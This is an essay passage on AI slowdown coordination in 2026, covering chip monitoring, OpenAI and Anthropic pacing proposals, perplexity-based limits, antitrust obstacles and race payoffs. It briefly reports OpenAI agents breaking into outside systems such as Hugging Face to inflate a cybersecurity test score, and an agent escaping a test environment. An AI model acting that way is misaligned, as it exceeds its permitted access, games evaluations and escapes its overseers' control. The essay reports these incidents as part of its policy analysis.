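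Counting chips is the strongest part of the plan, but it works only if each government knows where its own chips are. Kokotajlo worries that smuggling has already made this impossible for China. Even an honest Chinese government might be unable to account for thousands of chips, and the United States would assume it was hiding them. This differs from the usual case of private information because China wouldn't know the true number either, much as Truman didn't know the size of his own arsenal.

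The estimates for secret projects are also uncertain, and *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the group had different intuitions about them. Kokotajlo argues that people who fear secret projects should fear an open race even more. If 100,000 hidden chips could produce a superintelligence in two years, the largest companies could presumably do it within months. His argument is a good reason to prefer the deal to a race, but it does not show that the deal would be safe.

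Research transparency could even help a secret project. A commenter on the group's announcement argues that researchers will probably discover, and then publish, an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and would therefore restrict the spread of research. Kokotajlo would consider this with enough political support, but he thinks secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether a system was safe.

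Even perfect monitoring would not ensure that anyone acted on the findings. A critic in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum notes that officials could see the evidence of danger and explain it away. Kokotajlo considers a similar failure most likely, in which regulators approve a dangerous system because they wrongly believe it is safe. He hopes rival companies would argue that the system is dangerous, like opposing lawyers in a trial, and says people who find this risk too high should support a complete shutdown.

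The inspections would also reveal little about how a government treated its own people. Séb Krier, the critic the group answered, argues that the system would detect violations of the deal but not abuses of power. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that monitoring equipment could let governments read most of what people ask AI systems, and that no threat of destruction protects users' privacy. The group replies that the American government can already look inside data centres. Kokotajlo adds that the plan would still work with stronger privacy rules and without its ban on releasing the weights of advanced models.

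### Starting at home

Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order of the steps, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before asking China to match it. One rule he suggests would require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, which he thinks now take up about half. He tentatively estimates that this would slow AI progress by 25–50%. China would catch up only a little, because many of its advances follow American ones.

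Slowing down first would address part of the commitment problem. The United States would show that it was willing to make sacrifices for safety, and it could speed up again if China did not respond. American companies would lose some of their lead in the meantime, but the government would not have to move any data centres to Mongolia.

Friedman also wants to start small, with warnings between governments, limited inspections of civilian data centres and concessions that either side can reverse. He would add outside arbitration, notice periods before a country can leave, and domestic laws that survive a change of leader. These steps would let each government learn whether the other keeps its word before exposing anything vital, but they would take years. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and he fears that a company could make the decisive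 breakthrough while diplomats are still negotiating.

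## AI companies: proposals to slow down together, 2026

AI companies can slow down before governments reach an agreement. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that in some circumstances it would stop competing with a rival and help it instead. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed ways to control the pace of the whole industry. They have shared some data, and each has held back some of its own work, but they have not announced a common limit.

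### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised in its charter to assist any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would negotiate the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

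There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever acted on this promise. OpenAI would judge whether a rival shared its values and took enough care, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that each leading company may think it is more careful than the others. The promise also suits a race with one clear leader, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If one of them had an even chance of reaching AGI within two years, the others would probably have nearly the same chance, and OpenAI could say it was as close as any of them.

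Keeping its charter's promise to help a rival would also leave OpenAI without an outside option. OpenAI would put its researchers and computers at the rival's disposal, and the charter does not entitle it to profits or a vote in return. It would have to bargain for those when the rival was already close to success and least needed its help. The charter is a public statement, not a contract with another company, so a rival probably could not enforce the promise in court.

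### The exchange of late 2026

By 2026 the companies were discussing a shared slowdown in which each would keep its own project. In June, according to Felstead, Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the incident had forced the company to pause training. Anthropic's offer suggests a trust dilemma rather than the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline.

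*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes three steps. First, each company would admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts with roughly an employee's access, to check that it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

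On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to measure progress. Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to loosen those limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

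Amodei's second essay published the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. It proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training runs and releases. The law would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help develop its successors. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days.

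Elsewhere in the industry, the best-known statements of support are personal or conditional. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined. In July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They signed for themselves and could not commit their employers. Elon Musk signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training, and founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. Felstead observes that no laboratory paused in response, because none could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei's plan does not include Chinese developers until its third step, so American companies could start without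 them.

### What a six-week delay achieves

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei calls the delay very substantial in such a close race.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, estimates that Anthropic's delay of its training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff and existing models can keep improving the methods that the delayed run will use.

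Waiting periods would achieve more if companies observed them for every new model while AI was taking over AI research. The table gives Lifland's median estimates, which are very uncertain.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

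Amodei and Lifland could both be right about the six weeks. A late product may lose customers even if the research behind its successor continues almost on schedule. What the delay costs Anthropic matters to rivals who want to know whether it is sincere, while the two to three days matter for safety. (The time could also improve safety in other ways, for example by making the weights harder to steal.)

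Investors do not seem to have thought the delay would hurt Anthropic much. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). A company that secretly meant to race might also accept a delay its investors welcomed, so the delay is only weak evidence of Anthropic's intentions. One of StanislavKrym's readers points out that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from making models more capable to making them safer, which probably hurts it more than the delay does. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its own most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment.

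### The dispute over perplexity

A common limit needs a common measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose a model reads n tokens (words or parts of words) and gives the correct ones probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. Its loss is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely tokens.

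Pachocki argues that better prediction drives most of what AI can do. He proposes that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each company cross a limit only when it can understand and monitor its models well enough. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI measures loss on its internal source code. A researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers perplexity a better basis for limits than computing power, because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

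Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it does not measure what models learn during reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, such as how to solve scientific problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures from his article that compare loss with an index of capability. The table adds two hypothetical limits to the figures for four OpenAI models.

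| Model | Loss | Capability index | If loss may not fall below 0.89 | If the index may not exceed 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed | Blocked |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed | Blocked |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Blocked | Allowed |

The limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. If the two models had belonged to different companies, each company would have had a reason to support the limit that blocked its rival's model. A company unusually good at reinforcement learning should prefer a limit on loss, and one unusually good at pretraining should prefer a limit on the index.

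Anthropic's objection is still sound on its merits, because its Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. However, each company knows how its unreleased models would do on either measure and its rivals do not, so each has to wonder why a rival prefers one measure over the other.

A limit also gives a strong company a reason to look weak, whereas in the example of the failed inspections a weak party gained by claiming to be strong. The training set-up or the test format can shift the loss, as oaoage reports, so a company whose model had a true loss of 0.78 might be able to report 0.81 and appear to comply with a limit that bars losses below 0.80. Each company currently measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare only the trends.

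*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises two further concerns. One is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. The other is that companies could develop better training methods while they waited, then use them all once the limit rose. Critics of Plan A have a similar worry about stored-up algorithms.

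Anthropic wants to combine several measures, covering general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to game than one, but the companies would then have to agree on how to combine them. They could require a company to stop when it reached any one of the limits. In the table, that rule would block both o3 and GPT-4.5, so neither owner would gain from the choice of measure. But it would also block every other model except GPT-4o, and the companies might find that too strict.

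Embedded evaluators could check the figures without showing them to rivals, but an early trial suggests that the rivals would still have to take much on trust. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the findings of METR, an outside evaluator with extensive access to the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because publishing it could have helped other developers. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, so another competent evaluator might have reached a different conclusion.

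The exchange has produced one modest success. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors where the company stood. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was responding in kind. The two companies took matched steps, which the Baruch Plan lacked, but neither gave up much by doing so.

### Contracts, shares and competition law

Companies can enforce promises to each other in a way that states cannot, because a court can order a company that breaks a contract to pay. In the Baruch Plan example, B could not trust A to hand over 50 the next day. Two companies could write that payment into a contract, and the promise would be credible as long as the winner still had to obey the courts.

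AI companies could also swap shares. Suppose A and B are racing for a prize of 100, and A could raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points if it cut its precautions. As an independent company, A would gain 10 on average. If each company owned a quarter of the other, A would get 75 if it won and 25 if B won, so cutting precautions would gain it only 5. If each owned half of the other, A would gain nothing. A full merger would also remove the gain, which is one reason to encourage teams to merge, as Armstrong and colleagues recommended.

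Competition law is an obstacle to all three. Felstead explains that the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but usually condemn a promise to limit output without considering the reasons for it. An agreement to pause AI development could look like such a promise. A court is also unlikely to enforce a contract it considers illegal, so the companies would lose their advantage over states. American merger law forbids deals that may substantially lessen competition, and regulators would be likely to challenge a merger of two leading AI developers.

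The companies could argue that a pause protects the public, but the Supreme Court has rejected a similar defence. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, the Court called the argument an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might treat an AI pause more leniently because a catastrophe would harm people who had no part in any transaction. Even so, companies that agreed to a pause would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

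The legal risk of a joint pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, whose scheme Felstead discusses, propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause and other developers should pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, the legal risk is small, but no company can rely on the others to pause. A formal agreement with inspections and penalties would be more dependable, but those terms would be evidence that the companies had agreed to restrict output. As a compromise, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.

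Pachocki proposes that companies adopt the limits individually, which is close to the legally safest design and so provides less assurance. Felstead suggests that the competition authorities, which have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, should explain which safety agreements they would tolerate. A law requiring companies to stop at specified levels of capability would be a cleaner solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei also says some useful kinds of coordination will need government support.

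There are good reasons not to exempt AI companies from competition law altogether. Companies that agree to release fewer products may be protecting their profits, and critics have accused Amodei of seeking rules that would entrench large companies. According to Fortune (2026), he replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading developers.

### A rival outside the deal

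Suppose companies A, B and C race for a prize of 100. The race has a 20% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. If there is no disaster, A and B each have a 40% chance of winning, and C has a 20% chance. A and B each expect 0.8 × 40 = 32, and C expects 0.8 × 20 = 16.

If A and B slow down and C does not, C's chance of winning rises to 30% and A's and B's fall to 35% each. The danger falls only to 15%, because C is still racing. If all three slow down, their chances of winning return to the original figures and the danger falls to 5%.

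| | Chance of disaster | A and B each expect | C expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 20% | 32 | 16 |
| A and B slow down | 15% | 29.75 | 25.5 |
| All three slow down | 5% | 38 | 19 |

Companies A, B and C would all gain from slowing down together, but C does best if the other two slow down without it. A and B would lose by doing that, since the reduction in risk is too small to make up for their lost lead. They would gain only if slowing down without C cut the chance of disaster below about 9%.

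C's choice therefore depends on what it thinks A and B would do if it refused. If they would slow down anyway, C stays out and expects 25.5. If they would resume racing, C expects only 16 from refusing and does better to join. Anthropic's offer in June to pause if others verifiably did so has an advantage over delaying alone, because rivals that refuse can't count on Anthropic to slow down. Delaying alone might persuade rivals that Anthropic is sincere, but it could also lead them to expect Anthropic to slow down whether or not they join.

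Fear of disaster makes the condition harder to enforce. If A and B value a disaster at −100 instead of zero, each expects 32 − 20 = 12 when everyone races and 29.75 − 15 = 14.75 when only the two of them slow down. They would then slow down even if C did not, and C would know it. The companies most worried about AI may therefore have the least power to make others join.

An American law could compel C to slow down if it were an American company, but not if it were Chinese. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei thinks this lead leaves room for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to slow China down. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible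 and try to negotiate an agreement with China. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing.

Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the automation of AI research by about two months, which is shorter than the American lead over China. A slowdown of several years would outlast that lead, so the companies would need China's cooperation. OpenAI's leaders seem to recognise this, since The Decoder reports that Altman and Pachocki want an international body that could slow the most advanced development if necessary.
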